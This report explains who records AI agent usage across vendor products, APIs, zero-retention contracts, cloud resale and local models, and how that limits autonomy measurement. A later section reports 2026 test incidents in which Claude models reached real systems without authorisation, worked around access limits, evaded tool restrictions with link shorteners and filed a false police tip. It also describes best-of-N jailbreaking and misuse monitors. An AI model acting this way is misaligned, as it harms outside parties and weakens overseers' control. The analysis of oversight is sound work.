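# AI usage that no single developer sees: zero-retention contracts, cloud resale and local open-weight agents

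## How a request to an AI model is recorded, and by whom

Several computers handle each request to an AI model, and whoever operates one of them can keep a record. AI developers, the companies that train the models, use the records they keep themselves when they publish figures on how people use AI. Some of these figures cover agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for example, draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models.

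No developer holds records of everything its models do. Some customers have contracts that forbid storing their requests. Others buy the model through a cloud company, use it through another firm's software, or download it and run it on their own hardware. The usage a developer can count depends on the path each request takes and on what each party along that path keeps.

### Agents and the software around them

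A language model takes in text and produces text, both usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself, but software can offer it tools that can. A tool call is one request by the model to run such a tool, for example to execute code.

The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as an AI model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The result of each action informs the choice of the next. Anthropic used a looser definition in its study, counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The looser definition is easier to apply because a tool call is visible in a single request, while detecting a loop requires putting many requests together.

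A scaffold is the software that holds an agent's loop, tools, memory and approval rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is a scaffold around Claude. A run is everything an agent does on one task from start to stop, and usually involves many requests to the model.

Autonomy is how far an agent works without human direction or approval. It is a property of a deployment, which is the combination of a model, the scaffold it runs in and the people supervising it. The same model can run in an editor that asks permission before every change or in a nightly job that nobody watches. Measuring autonomy therefore requires records of the model in use, because laboratory tests of the model alone can't show it. Telemetry is the records a company keeps of how people use its product or service.

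The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Requests to that copy can stay on the user's premises, where the developer cannot record them.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The prompt first reaches the scaffold, which in this example runs on the programmer's laptop. Everything in the run passes through the scaffold, so it is the best place to log the run. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code saves a plain-text transcript of each session on the user's machine and keeps it for 30 days by default. Telemetry from the scaffold may also go to its maker and to the programmer's employer.

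The scaffold combines the prompt with its own standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends everything over the network. Encryption hides the text from outsiders in transit, but an employer can route its staff's requests through its own gateway, which can log them in full.

The request then reaches the server that runs the model. The developer, a cloud company or (with an open-weight model) the programmer may operate this server. The operator has to process the text to produce an answer. It also learns which account sent the request, when, to which model and how many tokens it used, because it uses these details for billing. It may also run the text through classifiers, which are automated checks that attach labels such as "possible misuse".

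The answer returns to the laptop, and in an agent's run it is often a tool call. The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, here a command to run the project's tests, but it never runs anything on its own, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The scaffold checks its approval rules and either runs the command at once or asks the programmer first. After the command runs, the scaffold sends the test output to the server in a new request. The server's operator receives the tool's description and the result, but not the code behind the tool. The result need not show whether the programmer approved the command or a rule allowed it automatically.

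The loop repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call, such as a final answer. If the model calls one tool at a time, a run with twenty tool calls takes twenty-one requests. But Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, so one request can cover several searches before any answer reaches the customer. In those cases, counting requests understates the number of steps.

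Outsiders also record some of the agent's actions. If the agent publishes its fix, the website that hosts the code stores the change; if it sends an email, the mail provider handles the message. Neither record necessarily shows that an agent took the action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed agent identifiers, which would indicate to the other party in an interaction whether an AI agent is involved, and which one.

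### Four kinds of record

Content is the text of prompts and outputs, including the tool results that the scaffold sends back to the model. It is the most detailed and most sensitive record, and providers usually keep it for the shortest time. By default, OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days as the normal limit for requests to its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model.

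Classifiers derive labels from content. OpenAI counts these labels as "metadata", but they belong in a separate category because they can be kept longer than the text. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as a violation of its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. Developers can also make labels for research. For its autonomy study, Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 on how independently the agent seemed to act. Labels are limited because someone has to decide what to measure while the text still exists. For example, a score for possible misuse can't be used a year later to tell whether anyone was supervising.

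Metadata includes the account, time, model and number of tokens. OpenAI has a wider category, "system data", which covers account details, usage statistics and billing information but no customer content. Providers can hardly run a paid service without some of this data, so they tend to keep it even where contracts forbid storing text.

Product events are actions in the scaffold around the model, such as a person submitting a prompt, approving or refusing a command, or interrupting. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the events that Claude Code can export. They include one for each request to the model, with its token counts, and one for each completed tool call. Another event records whether each permission request was accepted or refused, and whether the decision came from a person at the prompt, an automated script or the settings. Session and prompt identifiers link the events, so an analyst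 can rebuild the whole run.

If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, these events record later calls under that grant as decisions by the settings, the same value Claude Code uses for a rule that an administrator wrote months earlier. An analyst who counts only new approvals by the user will therefore miss some human direction.

Claude Code exports the events only if the customer turns the export on, and it sends them to a collector that the customer chooses. Anthropic offers a similar export to companies that build their own agents with its software kit. Claude Code also sends separate telemetry to Anthropic, which covers latency, reliability and usage patterns but not code or file paths. Users can turn this telemetry off.

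### Why token counts do not measure autonomy

Measuring an agent's autonomy requires knowing how long it worked between human interventions and what those interventions were. This information comes from product events joined into runs. It also requires some account of what the agent did in the meantime, from content or labels, because duration alone doesn't distinguish forty minutes of waiting for tests to finish from forty minutes of editing a live database.

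Token counts are tempting because providers have them for nearly every paying customer. They go wrong in two ways, and the first is arithmetic. In the standard loop each new request carries the whole conversation so far. If the first request holds *S* tokens and every round adds *D* more, the total input over *n* requests is

*nS* + *D* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If the first request is 10,000 tokens and each later one is 1,000 tokens longer than the last, a run of 10 requests takes in 145,000 tokens. A run of 100 requests takes in 5.95 million, about 41 times as many. The total grows more slowly if the scaffold trims or summarises older material, so a software update could change it even if people supervised their agents exactly as before. Claude Code counts tokens read from a cache separately, which lets an analyst remove some of the repeated tokens from the total.

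The second fault is worse, and no change in how tokens are counted can fix it. Token counts don't show whether a person supervised the agent, or whether an agent was used. Those 100 requests consume the same number of tokens whether the programmer approved each of the 99 tool calls or left the agent unattended. Someone who pastes in a 145,000-token document to get a one-paragraph summary uses as many input tokens as the ten-request run, without using an agent.

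The times of requests are somewhat better evidence of how much attention a person was paying. Requests that follow one another within seconds for an hour probably came from an automated loop with little human attention. A ten-minute gap is harder to interpret, because a person could have been checking the work or a slow test could have been running.

When product events are missing, a provider can partly infer what people did from the content of requests. In its study of API traffic, Anthropic had Claude read each sampled tool call and the conversation before it, then judge whether a human was involved. When Anthropic checked these judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right where it had found no human, but it sometimes found one who was not there. Claude can also miss human involvement that comes after the request, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work in a system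 that Anthropic cannot observe.

### Four ways of not seeing

In the simplest case, an observer never receives the record. Ollama, which makes software for running open-weight models, states in its *Privacy Policy* (2026) that it has no access to prompts or responses when people run models locally. At most, it collects details such as the app version and the number of requests. The model's developer may receive even less. Ollama can also launch Claude Code on a local model, according to the programming site Real Python, so the scaffold and the model may come from different companies.

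Under zero data retention (ZDR), which some business customers have in their contracts, the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after it has answered. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets out the exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers.

In other cases the provider stores the record but may not analyse it freely. Under its Private Retention arrangement, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Contracts can also restrict what the provider uses the data for. Anthropic may anonymise a business customer's data for research or statistics if the customer's contract permits it, but it is unclear how many contracts do.

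Finally, a provider may hold every request from a run but be unable to link them. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably group separate API requests into sessions when another company wrote the scaffold, so it studied API tool calls individually and whole sessions only in Claude Code.

These failures need different fixes. Shared identifiers could link requests that a provider already stores. A provider that isn't allowed to keep text could still compute statistics as the text passes through, if the contract permits it. Neither fix helps when the provider never receives a record, so someone has to find another observer for those cases.

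One party may have a record of a request that another lacks. On Amazon Bedrock, the platform through which the cloud company AWS sells access to models, a customer can log all its model inputs and outputs in its own account. The model's developer cannot enter the accounts where AWS runs the model, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. An observer's visible share is the part of all agent usage whose records that observer holds and may analyse. If the customer logs all its runs on Bedrock, its visible share includes them in full, while the developer's may include none of them.

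The table below compares the five main channels for the model's developer under typical settings. The API and cloud rows apply when another company wrote the scaffold, and the cloud row also requires that the cloud company, rather than the developer, processes the data.

| Channel | Content | Labels from classifiers | Metadata | Product events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | Developer stores it for a limited time | Developer keeps them | Developer keeps it | Developer receives them and can join them into runs, unless the user turns telemetry off |
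| Developer's ordinary API | Developer may store it, normally for up to 30 days | Developer keeps them | Developer keeps it, but cannot reliably join requests into runs | Developer does not receive them; it can infer some from content |
| API with ZDR | Developer receives it but does not store it | Developer may keep safety labels | Developer keeps it | Developer does not receive them |
| Cloud resale | Cloud company processes it; developer does not receive it | Cloud company may create them | Cloud company keeps it | Customer or scaffold maker may keep them |
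| Local open weights | Stays on the user's hardware | None, unless the user runs a classifier | Stays with the user; software maker may count requests | Stay with the user, unless the scaffold maker collects them |

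## What one developer's own records show about agent autonomy

Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026 combines individual tool calls from the company's public API with whole sessions from Claude Code, because each source lacks something the other has. The API sample is broad because Anthropic drew its 998,481 tool calls at random from traffic across thousands of customers and many kinds of software.

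The Claude Code records are more detailed, so Anthropic can use them to time the agent, count interruptions and compare new users with experienced ones. But they cover a single product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. For every other agent built on Claude, the study has only records of single actions, so it doesn't measure how long those agents work without a person.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

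Anthropic measured Claude's work in turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months Anthropic examined.

The study's best-known figure is the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly level, so the typical turn did not get longer. Anthropic focuses on the longest turns because they come from the most ambitious uses, which may indicate how other users will use agents later.

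The rise was smooth, even when Anthropic released new models. The company argues that the figure should have jumped at each release if better models were the only cause. It suggests that users were also coming to trust the tool, giving it harder tasks and benefiting from improvements to the product. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because people may need weeks to learn what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in capability could also produce a gradual rise.

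The 99.9th-percentile turn length fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic offers two possible reasons: the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have replaced open-ended hobby projects with narrower work tasks. New users can lower the figure even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose a week has a million turns, so the 99.9th percentile is roughly the thousandth-longest. If new users add another million short turns, the percentile moves to the two-thousandth-longest, which is shorter.

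Turn duration is also an imperfect measure of autonomy for any single user. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, as does an agent that splits its work among subagents running in parallel. Anthropic had recently released a mode for Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast. A user who switched to it would have shorter turns without supervising the agent more closely.

Figures from other observers may use a different unit. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry and reports a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's peak. But Jellyfish timed whole sessions, which can contain several turns, and its users may not be typical. The two results are compatible, but neither can be used to check the other.

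Anthropic also compared the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, which then lasted about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, though it acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The difference is weak evidence for that conclusion, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model might finish a five-hour task in 40 minutes.

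Claude Code use by Anthropic's own staff is better evidence that people were supervising less. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. However, employees of an AI developer are not typical users.

### Approvals, interruptions and decisions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic found that about 20% of sessions ran this way among users with fewer than 50 sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750.

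Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

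Another weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that it includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared five months later had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Part of the apparent effect of experience could therefore be a difference between people who stay and people who leave.

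Claude also ends turns by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, its most common reason for stopping to ask was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Another 11% of these stops were to request approval before an action. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so a change in training could shorten or lengthen turns even if users' behavior stayed the same.

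Anthropic's follow-up study in June 2026, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, came closer to measuring control. The company analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change or which commands to run.

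Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

The number of actions per prompt also rose with the user's expertise, from about five for users the classifier rated as novices at the task to about twelve for experts. The gap remained after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. A long chain of actions may therefore result from precise instructions by someone who knows the subject well, and is not in itself a sign of careless supervision.

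Anthropic could partly check these classifications because Claude Code also produces telemetry. The telemetry recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the classifier's labels for the type of work, but it doesn't test whether the classifier correctly judged who had made a decision.

### How a model scored a million tool calls

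Anthropic had Claude score the API tool calls from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that an action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy scores were low when the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions and high when it seemed to be operating independently.

Anthropic did not define every point on these scales and relied on Claude's general judgement instead. This allowed Claude to consider circumstances nobody had anticipated, but it also makes the scores better for comparing actions with each other than for establishing how autonomous any one of them is. If a later study used a different model as the judge, that alone could change the average score.

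The company then grouped similar tool calls into clusters and averaged their scores. Highly autonomous work was often routine. Automated checks on whether a computer system was healthy scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored higher for risk, at 4.4, but only 3.2 for autonomy because the agent was answering a user's request.

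Across the whole sample, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds. But any later review by a customer's staff would raise the true figure, so the 73% is best read as an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the requests.

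Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 tool calls in the sample, which is a fraction of the traffic.

Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic could not determine whether the cryptocurrency trades were executed. One of the riskiest clusters consisted of code for stealing access keys, disguised as ordinary software features. The company believes many clusters of this kind were security tests, but a single tool call in a test can look the same as one in a real attack.

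The averages also depend on whether the sample is drawn from tool calls or from runs. Suppose one coding agent makes 90 tool calls in a run with a programmer present, while ten email agents make one call each with nobody present. A person is present for 90% of the tool calls but for only one of the eleven runs. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents agents that take many steps. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls but probably makes up a smaller share of the runs.

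The published clusters leave out rare uses. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's analysis tool removes any cluster with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers, since a cluster from a single company could reveal that company's business. A task that only two or three customers give to agents will therefore not appear, even if they run it constantly. If a company were the first to put an agent in charge of something dangerous, the published clusters would show it only after enough others had done the same.

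Privacy rules also limit how far the classifiers can be checked. Anthropic's researchers could not read customers' data by hand, so they tested the classifiers on internal data where possible. People outside the company depend on Anthropic even more. In a pilot this year, it let outside research groups study their own questions using its usage data. The raw data stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the groups received only aggregated results after a manual review, so outsiders still cannot check a classification against the original text.

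### Usage outside the sample

The duration figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types prompts and waits for the agent. Claude Code can also run from a script or on a schedule with nobody at the keyboard. The June study leaves out this non-interactive use too, and Anthropic describes it there as "a substantial share of activity". These runs may well be among the most autonomous. Contracts and cloud companies don't explain their absence from the figures, because the runs take place in Anthropic's own product.

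The study's main article refers to "our public API" and mentions neither zero data retention (ZDR) nor cloud platforms, so it is unclear whether the sample included tool calls from ZDR customers or any usage through Amazon Bedrock. If the customers with the strictest contracts also supervise their agents differently, leaving them out would change the 73% figure, and no one could tell from the sample in which direction.

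Anthropic is more explicit about coverage in its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed transcripts from the Claude.ai chat product and from its "first-party" API. A later edition, with data from the spring of 2026, adds Claude Code and Cowork, an agent product for office work. In that edition, Anthropic defines first-party traffic as requests routed directly through the company. The index therefore excludes use of Claude bought through another company's cloud platform.

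The January edition also shows the risk of judging autonomy from one product. It divides conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works through the task with Claude or learns from Claude. On Claude.ai, the automated share rose from 41% in January 2025 to about 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. The share of conversations in which users gave Claude a task with minimal back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39%, then fell to 32%.

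People delegated less on Claude.ai between August and November, while the longest turns in Claude Code grew from October onwards. Anthropic suggests that new Claude.ai features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively, but it still considers the long-term trend to be towards automation. Someone with only that autumn's chat records would have reported a decline in delegation, rather than the rise in autonomy suggested by the longest Claude Code turns.

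The later edition supports the idea that the product itself affects how much autonomy people give Claude. Claude rated the autonomy it had been given on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of this gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they asked for the same kind of output. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt.

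Claude Code users also choose stronger models more often, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, because Anthropic still found a difference of 0.26 points among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet model. It is therefore risky to apply results from Anthropic's products to other companies' scaffolds, even when they use the same model.

Another company's records can also show a different mix of uses. Yang and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, studied usage data from Perplexity, a company best known for AI search, and found that productivity and learning tasks dominated. On Anthropic's API, software engineering is by far the largest use. Much of this difference is probably due to the customers each company attracts.

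### Holding a record and noticing what is in it

These gaps all concern records that a developer lacks or leaves out of its analysis. But a developer may also have a complete record of an agent's actions and still fail to notice that something went wrong. This happened in several incidents in 2026 during Anthropic's own tests and internal work, where no customer's contract restricted what Anthropic could read.

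On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were in cybersecurity tests, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found these incidents and missed another.

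Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It used an AI agent for the search, partly for speed, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August while gathering material to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

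Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. The record of the January incident had existed for months, but finding it depended on someone suspecting that internet access was possible and then searching the right files.

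The next report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covered less serious behaviour. It described cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

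Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a police website about unsolved murders and sent the Philadelphia police a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police did not know until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip.

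The police also had a record of the tip, which they found in the website's files after Anthropic contacted them. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune. The filter had prevented any harm to the investigation, but nobody had learned that an AI agent was filing false tips. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

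Usage statistics would not have caught this case either. In a study like the one from February, a single false tip would add one tool call to the totals, and its cluster would be too small to publish. Someone has to look for the individual event while the record still exists. Anthropic had kept its internal transcripts long enough that in August it could still find an incident from January. It normally deletes ordinary API customers' text within 30 days. If a customer's agent had sent the same tip on July 18 and no classifier had flagged it, Anthropic's copy would have been gone by mid-August, about seven weeks before the police heard from the company.

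## Zero data retention: what the developer gives up and what it keeps

If the agent that filed the false tip had belonged to a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic would have had no copy of the message even a day later. A provider that stores neither prompts nor answers cannot go back to the text to search for an incident or have a model score old tool calls for autonomy.

OpenAI and Anthropic each offer zero data retention (ZDR) only to customers they approve. OpenAI does not offer it on consumer ChatGPT plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

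### Training, logs and stored state

Customers can easily confuse ZDR with a promise not to train on their data. OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent to its API since March 2023, unless the customer opts in. That promise covers every API customer, and OpenAI can honor it while storing every prompt for a month.

OpenAI may store a customer's text in two places. One is its abuse monitoring logs, which usually keep text for 30 days, or longer if the law or a serious need for protection requires it. The other is application state, the data a feature must keep to work, such as a conversation that the customer's software will resume later.

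Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's text out of the abuse logs but doesn't change how OpenAI stores application state. If a customer with this setting uses the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for requesting answers, OpenAI still stores each response for at least 30 days by default. ZDR also keeps text out of the logs, and it turns this storage off. OpenAI then ignores any request from the customer's software to store a response.

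Anthropic offers ZDR for its API and for products that run on a business customer's API key, including Claude Code. It makes exceptions where it needs the text to comply with the law or combat misuse. ZDR does not cover beta products or the chat and Cowork products in Claude for Enterprise, so a company with ZDR may still leave ordinary records at Anthropic whenever its staff use chat.

OpenAI also lets customers choose a different setting for each project. A hospital group could use ZDR for software that handles patients' records and default logging for software that drafts job advertisements. A developer therefore can't work out what its records leave out just by counting the customers with ZDR, because some of those customers' usage may still be logged.

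### What survives

ZDR covers only customer content, so the provider still has its metadata. OpenAI also classes a "structured output schema", the list of fields a customer wants an answer to fill in, as system data rather than customer content. Field names such as "diagnosis" and "dosage" would reveal a good deal about the job.

The provider's automated checks on each request also continue. OpenAI, for example, scans images for child sexual abuse material when a customer submits them. If it finds a possible match, it keeps the image for a person to review, even under ZDR, because US law requires the company to report such material.

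The most important exception for agents is that OpenAI marks many API endpoints, the addresses that each offer one function, as ineligible for ZDR. These include the endpoints for conversations, hosted agents, uploaded files and large batches of requests. They may store application state even when the customer has ZDR turned on. OpenAI keeps the state for conversations and hosted agents until the customer deletes it.

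Two ZDR customers could therefore run the same kind of agent and leave very different records. If one writes its own scaffold and requests answers through the Responses API, OpenAI stores no lasting text. If the other uses OpenAI's hosted agent endpoint, the state of its runs may remain on OpenAI's servers for months. Whether OpenAI may use that state to study autonomy depends on the contract.

OpenAI may cache an encrypted, partly processed form of a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same text again, and it holds the results of background jobs for about ten minutes. When an agent uses a tool that another company hosts, that company's retention policy, not OpenAI's, applies to whatever the agent sends it.

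### Why Anthropic began to require storage

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and refused to offer ZDR on either model. Customers had to accept 30 days of data storage to use them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that this rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements.

Anthropic calls these two and their successors "Covered Models", its term for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the storage rule applies wherever a customer gets a Covered Model, including through cloud companies, some of which hold the stored text themselves. Customers could keep ZDR on older models, but not in any workspace with access to a Covered Model.

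By default, nobody at Anthropic could read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers could open one for a reason such as an automated flag, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. If a safety check stops 199 out of every 200 versions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 500 versions has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.995^500).

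This example doesn't fully justify storing text, however. Anthropic keeps its classifier results even under ordinary ZDR, so it should be able to spot several hundred failed attempts from one account without storing the prompts. The text would mainly help it learn what the successful attempt produced.

Storing data is easier to justify when no single request looks suspicious. Anthropic mentions espionage and extortion campaigns, which may consist of many ordinary-looking tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. It also mentions attackers who use a company's stolen credentials, since their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation that Anthropic reported in September. An AI agent delegated parts of an attack on roughly 50 organisations to other agents and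 kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It thought the rule could seriously harm its business if competitors did not do the same.

### Why customers wanted zero retention

Many of the customers who objected have their own legal duties. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists examples of material that only certain people may see, including legally privileged documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. If an Anthropic employee opened a flagged conversation containing a law firm's privileged advice, the review itself could be a breach. The firm would rather have its own staff review the conversation, because they already have the training and clearance.

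Storing data with an outside company also creates work for a business, which may have to tell its customers that another firm now holds their data, rewrite contracts and audit the new firm's security. It also creates another copy that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

Firms that build products on Claude also make privacy promises to their customers. Cognition, which sells autonomous software engineers, told Anthropic that companies trust its agents with real work only if that work stays private. The makers of some very autonomous products therefore want the same protection as cautious banks that supervise every step, and any estimate of what ZDR hides should account for both.

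Few of these customers seem to have objected to monitoring itself. According to Anthropic, large companies already watch for misconduct by their own staff and wanted help extending this to agents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Wells Fargo's head of information security, who said the bank had helped shape Anthropic's eventual safeguards "because our industry needs them". The bank wanted to keep the logs and the encryption keys itself while Anthropic ran the detection.

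### From August to December 2026

OpenAI announced its alternative on August 19. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough, but argued that the provider did not need to hold readable text. A few early customers were testing the system, and OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

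*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia on how Anthropic and OpenAI differed at that point. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only an alert.

That difference narrowed within two weeks. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic had developed it with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. This covered only their own internal applications, unless the maker of a product built on Claude had agreed separate terms. Anthropic could withdraw this temporary arrangement at any time. It extended the arrangement to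 Fable 5.2 when it released that model on November 9.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the public beta launch of EFS on November 24. According to Pogorelec, eligible customers could use it if they bought Claude directly or through Amazon or Google, while support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. Her list doesn't include Claude Code or Claude Enterprise, which Anthropic had also promised to support.

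By then OpenAI's documentation listed Private Safety Processing as an option for ZDR customers who met its technical requirements, and cited the white paper. According to the documentation, OpenAI can also, with written notice, make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer. It may then store the text in encrypted logs under Private Retention. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead apply Safety Retention, which lets staff read whatever its classifiers flag.

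OpenAI was also testing a system that restricts its access further than ZDR does. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a pilot of Private Inference on November 25. The system keeps prompts and answers encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. It is meant to prevent OpenAI from reading the text at all, whereas ordinary ZDR prevents OpenAI only from going back to the text afterwards.

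### How Private Safety Processing works

Under Private Safety Processing, the model answers each request as usual, and OpenAI's existing checks examine each request individually. The prompt and answer then stay in storage that the customer controls. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would provide the storage, but the customer would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy.

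OpenAI's automated systems next analyze related interactions together to find people who repeatedly test the model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. They also look for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by continuing to act after someone tells them to stop.

If the systems find a problem, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can share some of the text with OpenAI to appeal or help with an investigation, but OpenAI's staff can't open the text themselves.

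The arrangement therefore involves a good deal of storage, despite the name "zero retention". As Gogia points out, a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing some information. Private Safety Processing requires the customer to keep the text, whereas under plain ZDR possibly nobody does. A business that adopts the system will therefore hold a fuller record of its own agents than it may have had before. The customer could study that record freely, but OpenAI still won't be able to.

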